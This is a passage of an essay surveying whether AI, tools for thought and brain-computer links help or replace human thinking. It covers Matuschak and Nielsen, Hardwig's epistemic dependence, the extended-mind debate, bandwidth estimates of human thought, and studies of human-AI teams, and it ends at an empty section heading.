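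Problems that readers hadn't seen before would provide better evidence. A reader may remember what a certain operation does to a quantum bit and still be unable to predict how a circuit would behave without it. In his notes on an essay by Nielsen, Matuschak highlights the point that many important things are hard to measure and many easily measured things don't matter much. That is a good reason not to chase recall scores, but it doesn't justify the lack of a test here. Giving a few dozen unfamiliar circuits to readers who did the reviews and readers who didn't would be much easier than running the abacus trial in Vadodara.

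### Why so few people build them

The tools that have clearly changed how people think are mostly old or came from industry. Matuschak (2021), in *Tools for thought*, admires the spreadsheet, in which Dan Bricklin let cells hold formulas that refer to other cells. Users can change one figure and see how it affects the figures that depend on it. More recent efforts have achieved less. Appleton, in *tools for thought*, wonders why enthusiasts now treat apps for linking notes as the best example of a tool for thought. Matuschak, in *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought*, concedes that there isn't yet a real field, because projects seldom build on one another.

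In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, a response to the 2019 essay, Bernstein thinks that Matuschak and Nielsen set themselves up for disappointment by comparing computers with language and writing. He says that even Engelbart didn't claim so much. This seems right, and the record looks better when judged against the spreadsheet, though still modest for sixty years of work.

Matuschak and Nielsen argue that companies underinvest in new ways of representing things because these are expensive to invent and cheap to copy. Adobe put a great deal of money into its drawing program, Illustrator. Sketch then took some of Adobe's market with many of the same features, and Figma is now taking customers from both. Neither newcomer had to make a comparable investment in research. Such inventions are close to what economists call public goods, which markets undersupply because people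 can benefit without paying whoever provided them. Writing and numerals are extreme cases because nobody owns them.

Video game companies also see rivals copy their ideas, but they keep inventing new interfaces. Matuschak and Nielsen explain that many games earn most of their money in the first few months, so a later copy does limited harm. A tool that takes years to master couldn't rely on early sales in this way. Patents don't help much either, because a competitor can usually change an idea just enough to avoid infringement, and firms that have built nothing use vague patents to sue companies that make products.

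This economic argument explains why a company would spend less on such tools than they are worth to society, but it doesn't show that many valuable ones are left to find. Matuschak and Nielsen admit they can't prove that there are, but they note that small, motivated laboratories have made rapid progress and say that humanity "hasn't really tried very hard yet". The argument also doesn't explain why universities, which don't need to sell anything, haven't done better. Here Matuschak and Nielsen complain that people who build educational tools have often done no original work in the subject. Nielsen, who has done research close to differential geometry, doubts that children learn much of it from Logo, a programming language whose inventor wanted to immerse them in mathematics. He notes that professional geometers don't use Logo.

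### Now that an assistant can do the task

In 2019 Matuschak and Nielsen thought it plausible that tools for thought would matter more over the next few decades than research on AI with general human abilities. That now looks much less likely. In *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, Nielsen still lists tools for thought among his subjects, but the recent essays he features are mostly about other subjects, such as existential risk. Others are trying to turn AI assistants into tools for thought. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, Sarkar (2025), a researcher at Microsoft, imagines AI that helps people think better as well as getting the job done.

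Matuschak uses AI to make the tools themselves. In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT, Matuschak (2026) complained that researchers' ideas for better reading software get stuck in "research purgatory". One group's prototype colours the key sentences of a paper, and another's marks the citations that a reader has already followed up, but nobody can use both at once. He demonstrated a reading program that combines versions of these and several other ideas on the same page. He had also used AI coding agents to write an extension for his ordinary word processor. With it, he can read a paper book outdoors, talk about it into a microphone, and later get a transcript with the passages he mentioned filled in from a digital copy.

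The agents made an even bigger difference to two designers Matuschak worked with, who could program only slowly. At the beginning of 2025, their AI-built prototypes broke after a couple of changes. By the end of the year, they were inventing interfaces and refining them for weeks at a time, without needing to persuade him to program them. The agents do all the programming, and people use the time to look for better ways of representing things. This also weakens the economic argument a little, because a company loses less when a rival copies something that was cheap to invent, although agents presumably make copying cheaper too.

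Matuschak still finds the pace of invention "remarkably slow". He moves quickly with the agents, but his attention is scattered, and he and his collaborators have caught themselves going back and forth with an agent to avoid thinking carefully about a problem.

None of this gives someone who only wants a task done a reason to learn. Matuschak (2024), in *What's worth learning if we have AGI?*, looked for tasks that nobody could hand over completely, however capable AI becomes. When he asked GPT-4 to translate a program into another language, he had to correct a mistake himself. He regarded the need for his help as temporary, because the original program already determined what a correct translation would be. Someone composing a cello concerto, by contrast, doesn't yet know what they want. They find out by trying things and reacting to them, so handing over the process would lead to a different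 piece. The composer can use AI along the way but needs enough taste to steer it. Matuschak doubts that people will develop this taste if AI solves every problem for them from start to finish.

Matuschak returned to the question in *What kinds of learning will be valuable in a world with powerful AI?* in November 2025. By then, the best model scored 92% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while people with PhDs scored about 65% on those in their own fields. He still put the knowledge needed to supervise ill-defined work first on his list. He also feared for people's freedom if all knowledge became external and opaque, since those who understand their tools can shape society to suit their own values.

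The concerto example applies to less work than Engelbart would have wanted. It applies to an architect who wants a house to express something personal, and probably to much of politics. But Matuschak grants in the 2024 essay that it may not apply to medical diagnosis. A doctor needs judgement to decide what to examine next, but there is usually a fact about what is wrong with the patient, and a capable enough AI should be able to find it. Most patients would want a diagnosis from whichever is right more often, the doctor or the AI.

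## The case for handing thinking over

Patients have always acted on diagnoses they couldn't have reached themselves, and some philosophers think people should be less embarrassed about this kind of dependence. The English mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made a similar case in 1911, when he argued that schoolbooks were exactly wrong to tell children to think about what they were doing. Civilisation advances, he wrote, as people extend the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) interprets the remark as a prediction of automation.

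Whitehead's own example was written numbers. Before Arabic numerals reached Europe, dividing one whole number by another took a very good mathematician. Whitehead imagined how astonished an ancient Greek would be to learn that, by his own time, most people in Western Europe could divide numbers of any size. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle and should save for the decisive moments. A good notation lets people do routine calculations with less thought, so they can save it for when it matters most.

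But a child doing long division is still doing the division, even without thinking about why it works. Whitehead's numerals are therefore more like the abacus than the calculator, and they don't by themselves support giving the job to a machine. His account of zero comes closer to supporting that. He thought that the people who introduced the symbol 0 probably had no clear idea of zero as a number. They needed a mark to fill an empty column, so that fifty wouldn't look like five, and the idea of zero as a number developed gradually as people used the mark. If he was right, people can benefit from something long before they understand it, and may come to understand it only because they used it first.

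### Trusting people who know more

Most of what people believe also rests on work they haven't done. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to do it for all of them.

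Hardwig argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still believe it rationally if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. This holds even if the layperson couldn't repeat the research, judge the evidence or understand it. Hardwig believed in relativity, although he had struggled badly with first-year calculus and suspected that no amount of effort would let him follow the case for it. If beliefs like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person would have the evidence for a smaller share of what was known.

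Hardwig therefore rejects Kant's advice to think for oneself, at least as a rule for every subject. A person can choose a few subjects on which to be independent, but someone who tried to be independent on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who reads up on an illness and then self-diagnoses is making a mistake.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produces a rare kind of particle. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. One author expected a better technique within three years, so a physicist working alone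 would have finished long after the result was obsolete.

Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and in both, no individual has all of it in their head. Perhaps a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the group knows it, and each physicist is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". He thinks readers may prefer the second because it keeps the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it.

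Probably no one could live without this kind of dependence, and the argument for it does not rely on computers. Whether the argument extends to AI depends partly on where the chain of trust ends. Hardwig says it must end with someone who has the evidence, because a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert do nothing to show that the claim is true. In the physics team, somebody could defend each piece of the work. If nobody checks an AI system's answer, the chain ends with the system, and its users can judge the answer only by how often the system has been right before.

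Hardwig also says a layperson can refuse to defer when the expert may be biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks these concerns matter less between experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will catch anyone who cheats. If an AI system were better than every human expert, we would all be laypeople and would lose that protection unless other machines could provide it.

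Hardwig also defends belief, not understanding. A layperson can learn from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle and still have no idea what a quark is. People who refused to depend on experts would know less, but depending on them doesn't achieve Engelbart's goal of helping people understand more.

### Otto's notebook

Hardwig's layperson relies on someone else's mind. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that some of the things people rely on are part of their own. (Clark's name comes first because, according to a footnote, he believed this more strongly.)

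Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player whose brain implant turns the shape as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems clearly to be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their parity principle is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside.

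The more famous example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street too. We would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, although his brain and body might have been exactly the same.

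Clark and Chalmers think a notebook must meet certain conditions to count as part of someone's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it would be relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he accepts it automatically when he finds it. He also consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. Another person could also meet the conditions, such as an accountant, or a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. In 1998 they thought the Internet was "likely to fail" the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting, a description that now fits a lot of people.

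If Clark and Chalmers are right, much of what critics call outsourcing is just how minds work, and it is less obvious why anyone should judge a tool by how well people perform without it. Krakauer complains that people without their competitive artifacts are no better than when they started, but Clark and Chalmers point out that people also do worse without part of their brain. They accept that the abilities a person carries everywhere are interesting in their own right, but reply that a calculator that is always there when needed is effectively carried too.

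This seems fair for someone who will never lose the calculator. But testing people without a tool is also a way to find out whether they would notice if the tool went wrong. If Otto's notebook wrongly placed the museum on 51st Street, he would walk there without noticing the error.

### Why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4

Many philosophers think Clark and Chalmers have confused using something with having it as a part. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. They imagine asking Clark, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?", and have him answer that "it was coupled to the mathematician". The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Similarly, Otto's notebook may be only something he uses, even if he always has it with him and trusts it completely.

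Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on what the marks stand for, but nobody had to agree on what a pattern of activity in Inga's brain means. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of this kind and offer theirs as the one that best fits the evidence so far.

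Clark finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil is cognitive by itself. In a reply quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he also asks what it would mean for a single neuron to be cognitive. A neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4, yet it can be part of somebody who does. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams (a different Adams) and Maher also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they require the whole system to take responsibility for what its words and symbols mean.

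I​n my view of the exchange as it bears on Otto, Clark wins the point about the pencil.

The argument from parity depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not merely on his carrying it everywhere. But a critic can accept all the facts about Otto and still deny that the notebook is part of his mind. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defends the more cautious view that thinking is "embedded", meaning that it depends very heavily on outside props that are not part of it. Similarly, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If the cautious view explains everything the bolder one does, there is little reason to give up the ordinary boundary of the mind.

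Someone can accept the cautious view and still defend delegation, because both sides agree that people normally think with a great deal of outside help. But if the notebook is only a prop, what Otto achieves with it isn't simply his own, and he can't take full credit for it.

### A notebook that reasons

Clark has long called people "natural-born cyborgs", meaning that they naturally form hybrid systems with their tools, as Heersmink (2021) explains in *Varieties of Artifacts*. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this idea to AI. Because humans naturally build thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts, he wants people to reconsider both AI's threats and its promises.

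Clark also asks for safeguards. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical habits that stop delegated thinking from degrading a person's own. The idea is that people should be as careful about what they let AI do for them as about what they let into their heads. Clark told New Scientist that people can fall into a cycle where "offloading begets offloading", because those who hand over more thinking use their brains less and so hand over even more. He also worries that a power cut or a cyberattack could suddenly cut off AI services.

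This advice is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Otto, who accepts whatever the notebook says. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns against automatically accepting a language model's output, which it identifies as the main way that teams of humans and AI fail. It concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". A user who checks the model's answers is treating it as an adviser, so meeting Clark and Chalmers' condition would mean carelessly accepting those answers unchecked.

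Clark could reply that hygiene means choosing carefully which systems to trust, and that a person who has done so needn't check every answer. People treat their own memories this way, trusting them for most things but perhaps not for names. This reply is reasonable for a system that does one familiar job, but it is harder to apply to one that answers questions on any subject, because being right about train times is little evidence that it will be right about a rare disease.

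Otto also wrote the notebook himself. If he asks an AI system about something he has never considered, he hasn't already accepted the answer, and it would be odd to say he believed it all along. If he had, he would also believe thousands of things about medicine and tax law that he has never heard of. Clark and Chalmers could drop their doubtful fourth condition, but they would then need another way to avoid counting these as beliefs.

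Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, note that the early examples of extended minds were mostly about memory, for which a good tool stays as its user left it. They compare generative AI, by contrast, to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Their other example is a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's swing. The racket may feel like part of the player's arm, but it makes some of the decisions, and the player may not notice which ones. A notebook that feels like part of its user is probably doing what the user wants, but the same feeling is much weaker evidence with a racket like this.

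Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that working with such systems is closer to thinking with other people, though not quite the same. This suggests that Hardwig's expert is a better model for a reasoning system than Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers allowed that an accountant could hold some of a client's beliefs, but few people would say the client had therefore done the accounts.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), the most ambitious recent defence of the extended mind, tries to close this gap. It argues that an AI system can become part of its user's mind if the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as some part of the user's thinking, and each affects what the other does. Anyone who disagrees must either give up functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, or say what such a system still lacks. This is a serious challenge when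 the system keeps someone's diary or predicts which films they will like. But when it proves a theorem the user could never have proved, no part of the user's thinking did the same job, so the second condition seems to fail.

Even a system that passed every test might leave its user with little to do. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes an earlier passage in which Clark says that the human organism remains the core of an extended mind and "currently the most active element". It then considers the reverse, in which people extend the thinking of a machine. When someone passes a question to an AI system and passes the answer on, the human may no longer be the most active element.

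### Choosing what to lose

Defenders of delegation can accept that abilities fade. Whitehead noticed that many mathematicians disliked arithmetic and weren't especially good at it, and nobody thinks this made them bad mathematicians. People may also gain new abilities from a machine that outperforms them, as Go players did after the program AlphaGo beat the best of them. The difficulty is deciding which abilities are worth keeping.

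*Doom Researching* argues that the losses become serious when a researcher lets AI decide which questions matter and what to conclude. Whitehead wanted people to save their thinking for decisive moments, and this researcher hands those moments to AI as well.

Hardwig would add the ability to tell whom to trust, but people cannot keep that ability while dropping the rest. He admits that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, and that a patient who suspects a doctor is incompetent would usually need to know what doctors know to be sure. So someone who wants to judge an AI doctor for themselves will have to learn a lot of medicine, and nobody has time to do that for every subject they depend on.

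## The dispute over whether a brain link would keep people useful

Some technology leaders propose linking people's brains to the machines they depend on, mostly to speed up communication between them. They argue that people who exchange information with computers through their fingers, voices, eyes and ears will fall further behind as AI gets faster. A brain-computer interface that carried far more information per second would supposedly let them keep up.

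### From ten bits per second to a trillion

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, made this argument at a government summit in Dubai in February 2017. Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying that the merger of biological and digital intelligence is "mostly about bandwidth" and "particularly output". Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry each second, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. According to TechSpot, Musk put the rate at about 10 bits per second for a person typing on a phone and about a trillion for computers communicating with each other.

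"Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," Musk said in 2019, as Verdict reported. He said a fast enough interface would let people "go along for the ride". In 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that for an AI, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. He hoped Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in about five years.

Musk was still using the tree comparison in September 2026, when he told Chinese state television that people peak at about 100 bits per second. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment, the match between what people want and what machines do. He admitted that present devices fall far short of the link he has in mind, as 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports.

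Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging with superintelligent AI was people's best chance of surviving it, as Torres recounts in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a start-up linked to Altman that aims to increase bandwidth dramatically with less invasive devices (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want, which is a milder reason than Musk's.

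Bashkansky (2026) makes a similar case in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a company training models to turn brain signals, recorded without surgery, into text. In Bashkansky's picture of 2030, someone who takes off the headband feels as if they are talking to a powerful alien that wants to help but isn't sure what they want.

This milder claim could be true even if Musk's is false, because a better way to express wishes could help people who remained far slower than machines. Musk's own target of a million bits per second is still a million times slower than the trillion he cites for machines, so reaching it wouldn't solve any problem of an AI getting bored while waiting for people.

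### How Zheng and Meister counted

Two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology have tried to measure how much information people have to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, begin with a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. An average character therefore carries only about one bit, which gives

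2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Expert typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when typing random letters. The rate counts only the choices that matter to the task, so it leaves out yawns, blinks and how hard the typist hits each key, none of which changes the text.

Slow fingers could explain the typist's figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a delay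 took in about 18 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister list results from nearly a century of research and competition, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
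| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The senses take in far more than the typist's ten bits per second. One of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the typist's rate. The retina compresses this signal, and the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second. That is still ten million times the typist's rate, and Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained the gap.

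Musk also estimated that people type on a phone at ten bits per second, so he and the neuroscientists roughly agree on how fast people communicate. They disagree about the cause, which Musk thinks is the slowness of fingers and the neuroscientists think is the slowness of thought.

### Whether ten is the right number

The spread in the table suggests that "ten" is only a rough figure. Some of that spread probably comes from different ways of counting, since speaking can hardly be three times as fast as listening. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle prefers a range of 10 to 50 bits per second. He works for Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth brain implants, so he has no commercial reason to want the number to be low. Even at 50 bits per second, a person would use only a twenty-thousandth of the capacity of the link that Musk hopes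 for.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate of ten bits per second "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025), but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Angle calculates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second if each of 14 groups of joints can take ten positions and all are recorded ten times a second. Sauerbrei's point is a fair criticism of any claim that the whole brain runs at ten bits per second, but it doesn't help Musk's argument much, because people don't need to send AI information about their balance to keep up with it.

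The rate may not be fixed either. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of a tracking task from the surprises people had to correct for. People processed more information per second when the task was harder, which suggests they usually work below their limit to save effort. But the rate can rise with effort and still have a limit, and champions at memory and speedcubing are presumably trying as hard as they can.

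Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all of these measurements come from people who eventually had to move or speak, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed. Zheng and Meister call the belief in such a stream "the Musk illusion". They argue that because people could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, they feel as if they could do them all at once, when in fact they do them one at a time. This explanation is plausible, especially since speedcubers take about as long to study the cube as to turn it. But Jiang is right that the speed of any hidden stream is still an open empirical question. Musk's argument depends on it being thousands of times faster than anything people have managed to express, and he has offered no evidence that it is.

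### What a faster channel would add

If Zheng and Meister are right, Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about ten bits per second. They suggest he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could overcome the limit.

Suppose someone thinks about a question for 50 seconds and then takes ten seconds to type it. An infinitely fast link would cut the total to 50 seconds, and only faster thinking could cut it further. Musk's hoped-for link would be far faster than a person could use. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in ten bits every second, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than four gigabytes. The link could transmit all of it in under nine hours.

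For someone who can't move or speak, though, a brain implant can be a large gain. By Zheng and Meister's count, an implant that reads intended handwriting from a paralysed person's brain delivers about 1.5 bits per second, and one that reads intended speech reaches 62 words per minute, about half the typist's speed. But Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can speak, and could dictate text or tell a robot to fetch a beer without surgery.

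Angle answers that many of them want to control an arm, not have a beer poured into their mouths. Similarly, blind people may want to see their children's faces rather than hear a computer describe them. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses a one-bit decision. The player could send that decision to a robot that makes the throw, but would lose everything that made the game fun. This is a good reason to build implants that carry a lot of data, but it is unrelated to keeping up with AI. Angle himself says the low rate seems to "upend" the idea that people's input and output hold them back.

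He also points out that a small amount of information may still need a detailed recording, which sceptics could easily overlook. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. More electrodes can therefore make an implant more accurate even if its user has no more to say.

Jiang expects the benefits to flatten out for a related reason. A better recording helps at first because the system makes fewer mistakes for the user to correct. But the brain also prepares words that a person decides not to say and movements that they cancel. A device that transmitted all of these would have a higher data rate, but much of the data would be things the person didn't mean to communicate. The user still has to choose and confirm, which takes time.

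Musk has noticed a drawback too. On the podcast he granted that putting a complicated idea into a few words may force people to work out what is essential in it, and he thought people with faster links would probably become more verbose. If so, some of the delay the implant would remove is time people now spend thinking.

### What the brain would be for

Even if thoughts did flow faster than speech, an advanced AI might not need them. The roboticist Michael Milford raised this objection in The Conversation in 2017, a few days after Musk's speech in Dubai. He accepted that people might at first do things machines could not, such as make decisions that depend on subtle context. But he argued that as the machines improved, there would be less reason to include a person. He also wondered how a human could check that decisions were ethical when the machine had drawn on more data than any brain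 could comprehend. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, is blunter, calling the human in such a system a biological bottleneck.

A fast link could make it more obvious that the human part is no longer useful. While people communicate slowly, it is possible to believe that they have valuable ideas they can't get across. If a link removed the delay, anyone could see whether the system did better with them than without them.

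According to Verdict, the AI researcher Toby Walsh advised people in 2019 to rely on human strengths such as creativity, adaptability and social intelligence rather than compete with machines on speed and memory, advice that looks less safe now than it did then.

When the podcast's host asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, Musk answered that they might be a "source of will". He divides the brain into a limbic system, which produces desires for things like food and sex, and a much more intelligent cortex, which works mostly to satisfy them. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and in his benign scenario a superintelligent AI would do the same.

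This answers Milford, because people don't have to be clever to contribute by wanting something. But it undermines the argument about bandwidth, because people can express much of what they want in very few bits. A single bit is enough to stop a machine, and Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a lot to someone who already shares the speaker's background. If people are there to choose the goals, the speed of a telephone call may be enough.

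Musk could return to his claim about alignment and argue that human wishes are complicated, so an AI needs a great deal of information to get them right. That is reasonable, and it resembles Bashkansky's worry about the well-meaning alien. But no link can transmit a preference that a person hasn't formed yet, as with Matuschak's composer. The comparison with the cortex has another weakness, because an AI could carry on without its user, while a cortex can't separate from its limbic system. Whether the AI kept serving its user would depend on how its makers had designed it, and a faster connection wouldn't guarantee that it did.

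### Chess players with computers

People have worked with machines through screens and keyboards for decades, so there is evidence about what the human adds without an implant. Chess has the longest record. In 1998, a year after losing to the IBM computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in Spain in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

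The same essay describes a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Human-machine teams beat the strongest computers playing alone, including Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to analyze the right positions deeply. For years afterwards, people told this story to reassure workers about automation.

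Chess programs have since improved so much that a good one on a laptop easily beats any human, and a person who overrules its move will usually pick a worse one. People and programs still work together in correspondence chess, where the international federation allows programs and players have days for each move. Nearly all top-level games there now end in draws. A skilled player may still find a plan that the programs underrate, but opponents with their own programs can almost always hold the draw, so the skill hardly affects the results.

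If a correspondence chess player can no longer improve on a chess program, bandwidth isn't the reason, and a faster link between them won't help. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one takes only about five bits, and the player has days to send them.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Chess suits computers unusually well, so the pattern might be different in other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The tasks included diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews.

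Vaccaro and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. The teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If accuracy was all that mattered, it would usually have been better to use the stronger partner alone.

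The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened the results by 0.54.

One set of experiments shows the difference especially well because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits Hardwig's patient, who can't recognise an incompetent doctor without knowing some medicine. The results also count against the bandwidth argument,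 because the connection between person and machine was the same in both tasks and what changed was how much the person knew.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average, but the kind of task did matter. Teams had performance losses when choosing from a fixed set of options and seemed to have a small gain when creating something such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Better ways of dividing the work may exist, but only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

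These experiments used much weaker AI than people have today. They also left out jobs that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. Still, if the pattern holds, as AI overtakes people at more tasks, human help will make results worse at more of them.

A large trial with newer models found an even wider gap. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models, working alone from the same descriptions, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

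Advocates of a brain link could fairly claim this trial as support, because communication was part of the problem. Users often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always accept the right answer when a model suggested it. A device that read everything its user had noticed might have caught the missing symptoms, but a model that asked better questions might have caught them too. Users had plenty of time to type more, but they mostly didn't know which details mattered. The AI already had the medical knowledge needed to make up for that, so even a perfect link would raise the pair's score mainly by letting the AI do the diagnosis.

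Advocates could also reply that all of these teams consisted of an ordinary brain and a separate machine, whereas a close enough link would join the two into one mind. Bashkansky quotes Musk as saying in 2017 that with a tight enough symbiosis the AI "would be you". Bashkansky hopes that by 2035, devices that write to the brain will make people think faster even with the AI switched off. That gain in unassisted ability would answer Milford, at least until machines outperformed people again.

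However, this would require a device that improves the brain's own thinking, which is a different proposal from a faster connection and a much harder one. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, is cautious even about making the brain more able to learn. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that he considers drugs more promising than electrodes for research on this, and doesn't expect electrodes to reach enough of the brain in our lifetimes. Jiang doubts that a device could simply install a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's own hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes. He leaves open whether a device could ever write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

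## Whether a machine can do a person's understanding for them

A person who had facts written into their brain might still not understand them. A similar claim about AI in general became a popular slogan in 2026: "you can outsource your thinking but you cannot outsource your understanding". Whether that is true depends on what people have to do to understand something, and on whether a machine's work can count as their own.

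### Where the slogan came from

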